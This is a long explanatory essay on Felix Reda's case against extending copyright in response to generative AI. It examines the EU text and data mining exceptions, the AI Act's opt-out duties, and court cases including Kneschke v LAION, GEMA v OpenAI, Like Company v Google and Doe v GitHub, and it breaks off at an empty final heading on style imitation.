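# Felix Reda's case against extending copyright in response to generative AI

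## Who Felix Reda is and which copyright rules the dispute concerns

Felix Reda is a German copyright-policy specialist and former Member of the European Parliament. He argues against extending copyright in response to generative AI, systems that produce text, images, music or computer code after training on very large amounts of existing material. Authors' groups want a say over that training and payment for it. Reda thinks that new exclusive rights over training or AI output would mainly strengthen large companies and would harm open-source software and the public domain, the material that anyone may use without permission. His argument has two parts that a reader can accept separately. One concerns what European law already allows, and the other is a prediction about who would profit if the law changed.

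### From the European Parliament to GitHub

Reda, who published under the first name Julia until January 2022, entered the European Parliament in 2014 as the only member from the Pirate Party Germany and sat with the Greens/EFA group. His first large assignment was the Parliament's review of the EU's 2001 copyright directive. GFF, his later employer, still calls the result the "Reda Report" in its online biography, *Felix Reda*. His draft proposed uniform copyright exceptions across the EU, shorter terms of protection, and a stronger negotiating position for authors against publishers. SACD, a French collecting society (a body that licenses rights and collects payments for many authors or publishers), called the draft unacceptable. The German artists' coalition Initiative Urheberrecht generally welcomed it.

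The next law, and the one that matters most for AI, was *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called "the 2019 copyright directive". Reda was his group's shadow rapporteur, the member who follows a bill and negotiates on it for one political group. Axel Voss, a centre-right German member, led for the Parliament as a whole. Reda became a leading figure in the protests against the draft's Article 13, which critics expected to force online platforms to filter their users' uploads. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the Parliament rejected a request to vote on the individual amendments by 317 votes to 312 on 26 March 2019, and then adopted the compromise text. The directive also contained the rules on automated analysis that Reda would later cite in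 defence of AI training.

After a year at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he moved in 2020 to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, "Society for Civil Rights"), a German organisation that goes to court over fundamental rights. There he launched control ©, a project that aims to protect fundamental rights against "copyright overreach", according to Communia's *Felix Reda*. He has also worked with Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain. On GFF's website he argues for limiting copyright rather than abolishing it, saying that exclusive rights such as copyright "must be balanced with fundamental rights".

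Reda joined GitHub, where developers store and share much of the world's open-source code, in March 2024. FOSS Backstage's *Felix Reda*, a 2026 conference biography, gives his title as Senior Director of Developer Policy. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code to programmers as they work. GitHub also trains models itself. The blog page *Posts in "github"* reproduces a notice in which the company told users of its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans that it would train on their inputs and outputs unless they opted out. Reda's employer therefore has a direct commercial interest in the legal questions he writes about.

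Reda was working at GFF when he defended Copilot's legality in July 2021 (Reda, 2021), and AI News (2021) described him as "a researcher and former MEP". He joined GitHub more than two and a half years later, so the job cannot explain the 2021 article, though readers may fairly keep it in mind with anything he has written since. He also sits on the boards of GFF and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, and a speaker page of the conference CPDP lists him on the policy committee of Knowledge Rights 21.

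### What copyright covers

Copyright gives the author of an original work, or someone who has acquired the rights, the exclusive right to carry out or allow certain acts. It protects the particular expression of an idea but not the idea itself. For software, *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), says that this protection covers the implementation. Two programmers may solve a problem by the same method, but one may not copy the other's original code. Copyright also does not protect an artist's or writer's general style. The American law professor Bracha treats the claim that copying a creator's "style" infringes copyright as a mistake about what copyright protects.

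Copyright protects a text, image or piece of code only if it meets the threshold of originality, which requires some human creativity. Reda's examples of what does not meet it include a sports result in one plain sentence and the line of code "i = i+1". FSFE adds that only a natural person can be an author. Both conditions become important when a machine produces the text.

Disputes over AI mostly concern two of the exclusive rights, reproduction and making available. Reproduction means making a copy, including a technical copy inside a computer, so a company that downloads photographs to train a model reproduces them. Making available means offering a work to the public, for instance by posting it online. An exception that covers reproduction does not necessarily cover making available, so a ruling that a company trained its model lawfully would not settle whether the company may show a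 protected text to its users.

Copyright also lets rightsholders decide whether others may make derivative works, which are adaptations such as translations or modified programs. Free-software developers use this right in copyleft licences, such as the widely used GPL, which let anyone copy and change a program on condition that they share their adaptations on the same terms.

Exceptions limit these rights. American courts can apply a general standard, fair use, to new technologies case by case, while EU law relies on specific exceptions that must also pass a test. According to the recitals of the Council of the European Union text (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law), these exceptions apply only in certain special cases and must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests.

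### The campaign for a "right to mine"

Automated reading falls under copyright law only because a computer, unlike a human reader, has to copy a page to process it. In 2001 the EU exempted temporary copies that form part of a technical process. Reda remarks that without this exemption, people would need a licence to listen to music through digital hearing aids.

The 2001 exception did not help researchers much, because searching thousands of articles for patterns usually requires building and keeping a corpus, which is not a temporary copy. Although universities had paid for access to the journals, academic publishers used contract terms and technical barriers to try to stop researchers from downloading articles in bulk, on the view that a subscription covered only reading by eye. European research associations answered with the slogan "The Right to Read is the Right to Mine" and demanded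 an explicit permission in EU law.

The European Commission's first idea, in 2012, was a system of licences, under an initiative called "Licences for Europe". In 2016 it instead proposed an exception for research. White and Bogataj Jančič, in *Articles 3-4*, attribute the change to a realisation that licensing would hold back data analysis in Europe. This explanation comes from the side that won, since their guide gives the views of COMMUNIA and the library association LIBER.

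Reda's article goes straight from the researchers' campaign to the finished law, leaving out how the law came to cover more than research. The Commission's 2016 proposal was for research. The broader permission, which commercial AI developers depend on, was added late in the negotiations, after a proposal by the Dutch delegation. The campaign supplied the principle that anyone who may read a work may also analyse it by machine, but people who supported researchers in 2016 did not necessarily agree to commercial mining, let alone to generative AI.

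According to European Sources Online's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright and related rights*, informal agreement on the final text came on 13 February 2019, and the deadline for national laws was 7 June 2021. Reda's defence of Copilot appeared the following month.

### Articles 3 and 4, and the AI Act

Text and data mining (TDM), under the directive's definition, is the use of any automated technique to analyse digital text and data so as to produce information, for example about patterns, trends or correlations. Articles 3 and 4 together make up the TDM exception. Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*, compares their conditions, and the main differences are these:

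| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose of the mining | Scientific research | Any, including commercial |
| Lawful access to the work | Necessary | Necessary |
| Opt-out by the rightsholder | Not possible | Possible |
| Contract terms that forbid mining | No effect | Valid |
| Storage of the copies | Secure, for as long as research needs them, including to verify results | For as long as the mining needs them |
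| Rights under the EU's software directive | Not on the list | On the list |

The Article 3 entry in the first row covers universities, hospitals that carry out research, libraries and museums, which may work with private partners. An organisation does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and could get preferential access to its results, so a commercial AI laboratory has to rely on Article 4. The last row matters for Copilot in particular, because Article 3 does not mention the special rights in computer programs. Even a university that wants to mine source code therefore seems to need Article 4, which applies only if the rightholder has not opted out.

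Both articles require lawful access, which includes access to anything freely available online. This condition can restrict mining of paywalled material. Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining*, argues that it forces researchers to ask for permission to reach the data, which may bring back the obstacle the exception was supposed to remove.

Article 4 is the broader permission because it allows mining "for all imaginable purposes", in the words of Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, but it is weaker because any rightsholder can opt a work out. For works online, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. Reda's example is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated visitors should leave alone. The directive's recitals, which W3C's *Useful extracts from the EU CDSM Directive* reprints, also accept metadata and a site's terms and conditions. The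 directive does not explain how terms in ordinary prose could count as machine-readable.

Neither article provides for payment. Under the recitals, member states should not introduce compensation for TDM, on the ground that an exception for scientific research does minimal harm to rightsholders. That reasoning fits Article 3. Under Article 4, rightsholders can earn money by opting out, which reserves the right to mine, and then selling licences.

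Five years later, the EU's AI Act of 2024 added a duty to this scheme for providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that developers build into many different products. Under Article 53(1)(c), in the consolidated wording of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, these providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, they must identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". A neighbouring provision requires them to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements but not from these two duties, so a small open project has the same copyright obligation as Microsoft or Google.

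According to the Act's recitals, the duty applies to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. It covers only model providers. Quintais points out that an organisation that only assembles training datasets for others is not covered.

These rules matter here only if AI training counts as TDM. The AI Act's recitals are based on the assumption that developers may use TDM techniques in training, and Quintais considers it "mostly settled" that the definition covers training, including that of generative models. He leaves open whether it covers every copy made in building a model.

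### Copyright maximalism and Reda's three claims

Critics of the demands for stricter rules often speak of copyright maximalism, the view that every valuable use of a work should need the rightsholder's permission or payment. Matthew Lane, quoted in Pixel Envy's *I.P. Maximalism*, concedes that image generators can be infuriating for artists but argues that "copyright maximalism" has done a terrible job of protecting artists from exploitation. The label is a crude description of actual demands, since someone can want payment for AI training without wanting it for every quotation or search result. It does not appear to be Reda's own term. In 2021 he wrote of calls for "the broadest possible interpretation of copyright" and was astonished that they came from free-software developers.

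His case consists of three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

On AI training, Reda argues that copyright does not give authors exclusive rights over reading and processing information. Where the technology requires copies, he argues that EU law permits them under the text and data mining (TDM) exception, unless the rightsholder has opted out. This is mainly a claim about existing law, and courts can confirm or refute it.

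He holds that a machine cannot create a work in the legal sense, so what Copilot generates is neither a derivative work of its training data nor anybody's property. He also considers the short snippets it repeats from that data unlikely to reach the threshold of originality. This too is a legal claim, but it depends on how much a model repeats and how closely. The 2021 article discusses the training and the output but not the model itself. A model may retain parts of its training data in a form that users can extract, which specialists call memorisation. Quintais lists whether such a model itself contains unauthorised copies as a separate legal question.

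Reda's claim about who gains is economic and political. He argues that any extension of copyright strengthens the far more common restrictive licences along with the copyleft ones. He also argues that protecting machine-made works would chiefly benefit the technology corporations best placed to develop AI and run it at scale, and in 2021 the one he named was Microsoft. No court can decide this claim, because it depends on how markets for licences and AI models would develop under rules that mostly do not exist yet.

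## Whether training an AI model needs the rightsholder's permission

### From reading a book to training a model

Reda begins his defence of AI training by pointing out that a person who takes a book off a bookshop's shelf and starts reading infringes no copyright. A computer has to copy what it reads, but Reda argues that EU lawmakers have exempted such copies, most recently in the text and data mining (TDM) exception. He concludes that training is lawful unless the rightsholder has opted out.

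The comparison with reading explains why lawmakers might want an exception for training, but it doesn't remove the need for one. The EU's 2001 copyright directive gives rightsholders control over "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form", so a developer who copies a million articles needs an exception. Reda accepts this, and his conclusion therefore depends on his interpretation of the exceptions. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues more radically that training is not reproduction as such, because it encodes statistical patterns instead of fixing protected expression. Even if that is right, developers usually copy works by downloading and storing them before training begins, and Bonadio also falls back on Article 4.

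Reda claims a little more in his 2021 article than this argument supports. He wrote that scraping any copyrighted work is legal in Europe "regardless of the licence used". That holds for the GPL, which does not reserve mining, but a licence that expressly forbids mining might count as an opt-out if software can read it. He also wrote that the Google Books case had made the position clear in the United States. But that case was about a searchable index of scanned books that showed users short extracts, and the judges who found it to be fair use did not have to consider a system that writes new text.

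### The objection that generative training is not mining

Tim Dornis, a law professor in Hanover, and Sebastian Stober, a professor of artificial intelligence in Magdeburg, make the most developed case against this argument in *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle* ("Copyright and the training of generative AI models", 2024). Initiative Urheberrecht, which represents about 140,000 authors and performers through 45 member organisations, commissioned the study.

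Dornis and Stober distinguish between semantic information, which is what a work conveys, and syntactic information, which is how the work conveys it. A program that counts how often ten thousand news articles mention inflation extracts only semantic information. A language model also learns how the articles are written, because it has to produce sentences itself. Dornis and Stober argue that lawmakers designed the text and data mining exception only for evaluating semantic content, so it cannot cover a technology that also exploits the expression. In heise online's interview *Copyright and AI training*, Stober described the difference as one of purpose. He said that mining extracts new findings from a collection, whereas a generative model can only produce more data that resembles its training data.

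The study also argues that current models memorise training data and therefore contain copies of it, even though nobody designed them to store any. On this view, a company that lets the public use or download such a model makes parts of the copied works available, which is a separate act that the TDM exception does not cover. This matters to authors in Europe because German copyright law does not reach copies made while training a model in California. But if offering the model to users in Germany is itself a use of the works, German law applies and German courts can hear the case.

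Dornis and Stober make a fallback argument in case a court does apply the TDM exception to training. Copyright exceptions must also pass the three-step test, which among other things forbids them to conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. They conclude that training fails this test because it uses all the expression in a work and so takes over the exploitation that copyright reserves to the author.

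### Reda's replies

Infojustice, a website on copyright and the public interest, published Reda's response to the study in 2024. The site introduced him as a former Member of the European Parliament and did not mention that he already worked for GitHub. His later arguments deserve more attention than his opening claim that the authors "are not known for legal analysis of copyright", which is weak because Dornis holds a chair in civil law and industrial property.

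Reda says European lawmakers settled the matter in the AI Act by clarifying that the exception for commercial mining and its opt-out apply to AI training. The Act's duty to respect opt-outs supports him well, since nobody needs to opt out of a use that already requires permission. Dornis told heise online that the Act does not support this conclusion, because lawmakers never examined the technology closely enough to decide the question. Stober distinguishes between collecting data, which the TDM rules allow, and training a generative model on it. His distinction would leave the opt-out duty with some purpose, but the right to assemble a dataset would be of little use to a company that could not then train on it. The European Commission, whose view does not bind the courts, appears to agree with Reda. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen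 insisted that the exception covers AI training under both laws.

Dornis and Stober call the 2019 directive a relic of the AI stone age. Reda replies that supporting AI innovation was an express objective of the exception, and that a law meant to encourage innovation naturally covers things nobody has invented yet. He adds that generative applications did exist during the negotiations, and that negotiators discussed them, mainly as automated text generation and voice assistants. He took part in those negotiations, so his account is valuable, though he is hardly a neutral witness. It refutes the claim that nobody had thought of machines that write, but it does not show that lawmakers had weighed what would happen to illustrators or journalists if such machines became good enough to compete with them. Dornis and Stober also give a rule's purpose priority over what its drafters had in mind,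 so their conclusion could stand even if they are wrong about the history.

Reda's reply on syntax is his least successful. He calls the study's argument indefensible because "syntactic information is not protected by copyright to begin with". In ordinary English, syntax means grammar, which no one can own. But Dornis and Stober use the word to mean the particular arrangement of words, colours or notes in which an author expresses something. One of their headings describes syntax in this sense as what copyright protects, so Reda is rejecting a claim they do not make.

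The directive's definition provides a better answer. It covers "any automated analytical technique" that generates information and does not limit the analysis to meaning. Scholars who count word frequencies to identify the author of an anonymous play study the text's form, not its message, and it would be strange if an exception created partly for the digital humanities excluded them. So analysing expression can still be TDM. Dornis and Stober could reply that those scholars learn something about the play, while a developer wants a machine that writes plays. The real disagreement is over whether a model's parameters, the numbers that record how words tend to go together, count as "information" when no human will read them. The definition does not require that anyone read the information, which favours Reda's side.

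Reda's argument is harder to sustain when a model memorises the works it was trained on. Article 4 allows copies to be kept only as long as the mining requires, and lyrics that remain in the finished model, where a user can extract them, are difficult to describe as a copy made for analysis. The Munich Regional Court relied on memorisation in GEMA v OpenAI when it held that the exception did not cover training that leaves song lyrics in a model. Wyczik (2025) criticises the ruling in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* for mistaking training for copying.

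Reda's reply on the right of making available is stronger, at least for most works. Rightsholders constantly complain that they cannot find out whether a company trained on their works, and Initiative Urheberrecht demands a right to know. In the Infojustice comment, Reda asks how a company can be offering works to the public if the public can neither reach them nor discover what they are. EU law defines the right by whether people may access a work from a place and at a time they choose, and a model gives them no such access to the great majority of the works it was trained on. His argument is weaker for works a model has memorised, because someone who asks for a famous song and receives its text has access to that song, even without knowing what else is in the training data.

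He also suspects this claim was "shoehorned in" to bring foreign training under German law. The study openly states that the claim would have this effect. Whether the claim is correct depends on what models retain and what users can get out of them.

The comment does not address the three-step test or the study's point about timing, which affects Reda's original example, Copilot. Dornis and Stober argue that no exception covered training done before the directive's deadline in June 2021. Copilot was already in use when Reda defended it in July 2021, so GitHub must have done at least part of the training before the deadline. If the copying took place in the United States, its legality depended on fair use, and the European exception Reda described was irrelevant.

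### Kneschke v LAION

The first important European ruling concerned photographs. LAION, a German non-profit association, published a free dataset of nearly six billion links to pictures on the web, each paired with a description. Companies and researchers have used it to train image generators. The dataset does not include the pictures themselves, but LAION downloaded each one while building it so that software could check whether the description matched. One was by the photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued over the download. LAION had taken his picture from the website of a photo agency whose terms of use prohibited automated access.

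The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the exception for scientific research, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. The court did not have to decide whether an opt-out in ordinary prose is machine-readable, but said it might well be, since AI systems can now understand prose. Kneschke appealed, and the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled against him on 10 December 2025. It found that both the general exception and the research exception protected LAION. Comparing a picture with its description counts as TDM under the directive because it is an automated analysis that produces information about how the two correspond.

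The general exception allows opt-outs, so the appeal judges had to consider the agency's terms. They held that the prohibition in those terms did not count, because no one had shown that software could reliably read and act on such a sentence in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The result might be different for a picture downloaded today. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

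This is a solid but limited success for Reda. It confirms that an organisation may copy protected works on a very large scale to prepare a training dataset, even when others will later use the dataset commercially. But LAION did not train a model with the copy at issue, and checking captions is analysis even in Dornis and Stober's narrow sense. The case also shows how little control an opt-out can give an author. The photo agency, not the photographer, decided what notice its website carried for visiting software, and the same picture may well appear on other sites without an opt-out. Dornis made a similar complaint to heise online, saying that nobody can add a notice to books that readers already own, and that once a work has spread online, its author can hardly attach a reservation to every copy.

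### Like Company v Google

The question of generative training reached the EU's highest court in a case about a chatbot's summary of a news article. Like Company, a Hungarian firm, runs a free news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the summary included a 25-metre pool and critics' worries, neither of which was in the article.

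Like Company sued Google in Budapest, claiming that Google had used the publisher's articles both to train Gemini and to answer users. Like Company relied only on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and told the court that it claimed no copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Two of them were whether training involves reproduction and, if so, whether the text and data mining (TDM) exception permits it.

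Legal scholars doubted early on that this was the right case for such questions. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the exception's application to AI training "the billion-euro question" but found its connection with the facts of the case "spurious at best". The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright academics, described the reference as "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious.

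Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the Court in this case, delivered his Opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommends that the judges refuse to answer the training questions because they are hypothetical. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also considers that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the right the company relies on would not cover it anyway.

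In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) nevertheless answers the questions for completeness, largely as Reda would. He finds that training on protected works involves reproduction, which rules out Bonadio's more radical defence. But he concludes from the wording, context and purpose of the TDM exception that it generally permits those copies, which contradicts Dornis and Stober's central claim.

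Szpunar also concludes that training under the exception passes the three-step test: it is a special case, it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the works, and it does not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholders. His conclusion about normal exploitation will probably remain the most disputed. Dornis and Stober count competition from generative models against training, and *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a legal analysis of the same case, also treats competition as relevant to the test when AI output replaces original works. Suppose an image generator takes away most of a stock photographer's customers without ever producing a picture that resembles one of his. No single output infringes his copyright, but he loses most of his income to a product that the developer needed photographs like his to build. A court will agree with Szpunar if it regards this as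 ordinary competition, but it will have a reason to limit the exception if it thinks copyright should secure that market for the photographer.

*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the conditions of Szpunar's permission. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or circumvent technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs. Robots.txt and the separate signal that Google offers websites are both suitable ways to opt out. Even a reservation in a site's terms of use can be enough if current crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, can reliably interpret it. As in the Hamburg appeal ruling, the validity of a prose opt-out depends on what software can read at the time. Reda's exception may therefore become narrower as AI improves, because a sentence that no crawler could interpret in 2021 may be a valid reservation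 in 2026.

Szpunar points to the summary of training content that the AI Act requires as a way to check whether developers obey. The summary may help a large publisher whose website appears in it, but it is less likely to help a single photographer, because it does not have to list individual works.

The parts of the Opinion that matter for Like Company are mostly about the chatbot's answers. Gemini can fetch web pages when a user asks a question and base its reply on them, and the Court of Justice of the European Union reports that Szpunar regards this as potentially infringing. It depends on whether the chatbot got round a paywall or similar barrier, or whether its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. If such wording appears systematically in the answers, the provider is also making the article available to the public. Anyone may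 still repeat the facts, which agrees with Reda's starting point that copyright does not control information. Rijo reports that, by this standard, the summary about the dolphins probably does not infringe.

The Opinion does not bind the Court. On training, it carries less weight than Advocates General's opinions usually do, because Szpunar warns that his answers to the hypothetical questions are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. The judges began deliberating after he delivered it, and no judgment appears to have followed by late November 2026. If they accept his advice on admissibility, they will not rule on training, and the question will have to wait for a case in which the claimant can show that a company trained a model on his or her work.

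## Whether AI output infringes copyright and who should own it

### Reda's argument about Copilot

A model's output may infringe copyright even if its training was lawful. In 2021 critics of GitHub Copilot argued that its suggestions were derivative works of the code it had learned from, because it could not have made them without that code. Much of the code was under the GPL, so on this view the suggestions had to be licensed under the GPL too. Reda gave two replies, one about how little of the code Copilot repeats and the other about who wrote the rest of its output.

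Reda thought that the short snippets Copilot repeats were unlikely to reach the threshold of originality. Without that threshold, two authors who happened to write the same trivial line would be in conflict. He compared Copilot's critics to European press publishers, who lobbied for a separate right because copyright did not let them stop search engines from showing single sentences.

Reda also argues that "where there is no creator, there is no work", so Copilot's code cannot be a work, derivative or otherwise. He concludes that the output is in the public domain and calls this good news for the open movement.

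That conclusion goes too far, because Copilot's output can be free of new rights and still contain another programmer's protected expression. Similarly, a photocopier is not an author and its copy of a novel is not a new work, but anyone who sells the copies infringes the novelist's copyright. One of Reda's readers asked what would stop him from training a model on the Beatles catalogue until it reproduced the songs almost exactly, and then treating the results as public domain.

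Reda probably did not mean to allow this, since his point about originality implies that a sufficiently original excerpt would infringe. He was also right that output is not a derivative work merely because the model needed the training data, but the lawyer Andres Guadamuz gave a better reason on his blog TechnoLlama. The GPL defines modifying a program as copying or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". Code that takes no protected expression from a GPL program needs no permission, so the licence does not apply to it, however much the model learned from GPL code.

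### The Quake III function

Programmers soon found that Copilot had reproduced a function from the computer game Quake III word for word, including the swearing in its comments. The game's developer, id Software, had released the code under the GPL. The function is hard to dismiss as trivial. It quickly estimates one divided by the square root of a number, a calculation that 3D graphics need constantly. It treats the number's binary digits as an integer, halves that integer, subtracts the result from a fixed constant, and improves the estimate with one more step of arithmetic.

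Several readers raised the Quake function in comments under Reda's article. One argued that it clearly deserved protection because very few people could have written it. But that argument concerns the method, which copyright does not protect and which Quake's programmers had not invented. The method leaves limited freedom in how to write the roughly twenty lines of code, although it does not dictate the swearing they contain. Guadamuz, replying to comments on TechnoLlama, thought that twenty lines would not be enough for infringement and warned programmers against wanting lawsuits over so little. His view is reasonable, but the case is borderline, and Reda's expectation about short snippets does not settle it.

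GitHub's own figures from 2021 suggested that such copying was rare. Its researcher Albert Ziegler examined 453,780 suggestions and found 473, about 0.1%, that matched training code exactly for at least 60 words. Most were common passages from the beginnings of files. This supports Reda, but a programmer who received a hundred suggestions a day would still have seen a match about every two working weeks. The count also left out shorter matches and code that Copilot had copied with small changes, and it covers only Copilot as it was in 2021.

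A commenter on TechnoLlama also pointed out that code that appears often is not necessarily trivial. Free licences allow anyone to copy a program, so an intricate function can appear in many projects. Researchers suspect that models memorise mainly text that is repeated in their training data, which would put well-known works at particular risk.

### GEMA v OpenAI

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German collecting society for music, in its case against two OpenAI companies. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns the lyrics of nine German songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and three songs by Rolf Zuckowski. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics.

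GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the words of a song, or for its chorus or first verse, without letting it search the web. It returned recognisable lyrics, sometimes mixed with invented lines. OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked these answers. To show how easily a user can provoke such output, it presented a riddle of thirteen questions whose answers, strung together, produced lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, because GEMA's lawyers, by contrast, had supplied little more than a title. They also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and complex.

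OpenAI argued that its models learn relationships between words from the training data as a whole. The court did not think it had to decide exactly how memorisation works. EU law covers copies in any form, so it was enough that the models contained the lyrics in a fixed form and that people could retrieve them with technical help. Nobody had to identify where in the model the lyrics were. The judges compared the models to an MP3 file, which is a copy of a song even though it discards some of the sound.

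The answers infringed copyright as well. LG München I found even fifteen words from "Männer" original enough for protection because of their rhythm, deliberate repetition and contrast between men's outward strength and inner fragility. Answers that included invented lines still infringed because the original remained recognisable. Advocate General Szpunar later proposed a similar test for chatbot answers. The court held OpenAI liable rather than the user because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models, while a simple question does not determine the content of the answer. It left open whether a user who provokes a copy with elaborate instructions could be responsible instead.

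The ruling contradicts Reda's inference that text with no human author is in the public domain, because it found that such text infringed songwriters' rights. Like Reda, the judges held that an excerpt must be original to be protected. His guess about code may also be right in most cases, since programmers have less creative freedom than songwriters, but an excerpt of only fifteen words can be original enough for protection.

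Reda's premise that only humans create works also still holds, and the judges used a similar idea against OpenAI. They refused to apply the exception for pastiche, an artistic imitation of an existing work, partly because a model has no personality to express. If machines cannot be authors, AI companies cannot own the output as its author, but they may also lose defences that the law gives to human artists.

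The court agreed with Reda that the text and data mining (TDM) exception applies to AI in principle and covers preparing training data. But it added that the exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorisation. Few developers could promise that a large model has memorised nothing, so this condition could make the exception much less useful to them.

The judgment was not yet final in 2026. Förster (2026), a law professor, listed an appeal as pending in April and noted that some legal scholars supported the ruling. The appeal was before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and a July copy of the judgment still gave no date for that court's decision.

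Meanwhile the regional court extended its approach to music on 31 July 2026, when LG München I (2026) ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose software generates songs. GEMA's side had entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style for six songs, but no melody. It repeated the same instructions 176 times for "Atemlos" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", and GEMA says it then chose the most striking result for each song. These results are good evidence that Suno's software can reproduce a song, but they do not show how often an ordinary user would get a reproduction. Courts elsewhere may also disagree with the Munich court's view that a model contains copies. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that this view contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

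### Doe v. GitHub

The American lawsuit over Copilot has gone better for the AI companies so far. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022, before Reda joined GitHub. They claimed that Copilot reproduced their code without the attribution that open-source licences require. They argued that this broke the licences and violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits removing copyright notices and similar information from protected works.

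The trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the DMCA claim. According to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*, he noted that the programmers had not identified a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work". They appealed, and on 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal. Writing for the three judges in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and could therefore sue. But he held that Copilot does not remove notices from a copy of an existing program, because it generates new code that never contained them. The judges declined to consider a separate theory about the training input because the programmers had forfeited it.

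*Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights organisation, welcomed the decision as a refusal to extend a narrow rule to create a new source of liability. Reda made a similar argument in 2021 against widening copyright to stop Copilot. But the appeal concerned only the DMCA claim, so the court did not decide whether Copilot's output can infringe copyright. The court's summary calls that output "new works", which seems to contradict Reda's view, but the judges were not deciding whether a machine can be an author.

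The programmers' claim for breach of the open-source licences survived Tigar's dismissal, as National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports. A fair use defence could still defeat it. As Michael Weinberg of New York University explained before the lawsuit began, in Techdirt's *If GitHub Copilot Is A Copyright Problem, Perhaps The Problem Is Copyright*, someone whose copying is fair use does not need a licence and can ignore its conditions. GitHub's terms of service might also give it permission to use the code that people upload.

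### Who would own AI output

Reda warned that critics who call Copilot's output a derivative work would unintentionally extend copyright to everything AI generates. A music label could then train a model on its catalogue, generate every imaginable tune and forbid others to use them. Publishers could do the same with millions of sentences. Reda wrote that companies were already lobbying for such protection at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for copyright and patents, and that large technology companies would gain most from it.

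The critics do not have to accept this consequence. A court can find that a suggestion copies a GPL function without giving anyone new rights in the suggestion. The Munich court found that the chatbot's answers infringed without needing to decide who owned them.

Reda's warning does apply to people who want protection for AI output as such. Such protection would still not give the label a complete monopoly, because copyright only forbids copying. A songwriter who independently writes a tune that is already in the label's archive does not infringe, and the label would have trouble proving that the songwriter had heard one tune among billions. But a songwriter who cannot afford a lawyer may give in to a threat anyway, so the harm Reda describes could occur even if the label would lose in court.

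Ukraine has since created such a right. Its copyright law, in force since January 2023, grants 25 years of protection to material that a computer program generates without a person's direct involvement. The program's owners or its licensed users can hold the right. Britain's 1988 copyright act had already gone further, giving computer-generated works without a human author 50 years of protection. Reda's statement that copyright "has only ever applied to intellectual creations" is therefore too sweeping, although it fits the EU's definition of a work.

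Who would gain depends largely on whom a law names as owner. According to LG München I, Suno offers up to 2,000 songs a month for 30 dollars and lets paying users use them commercially. Reda's prediction would be right if the law made Suno the owner. If users were the owners instead, millions of people would hold the rights, and Suno would profit mainly from subscriptions, which would become more valuable.

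Keeping AI output in the public domain avoids this problem but is harder in practice than Reda's article suggests. A programmer who rewrites and combines Copilot's suggestions may own that contribution. One reader asked how anyone would show that part of a program was in the public domain once a company had published it under a restrictive licence. Outsiders usually can't tell which lines a machine wrote, so copying any of them would be risky.

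### Imitating a style

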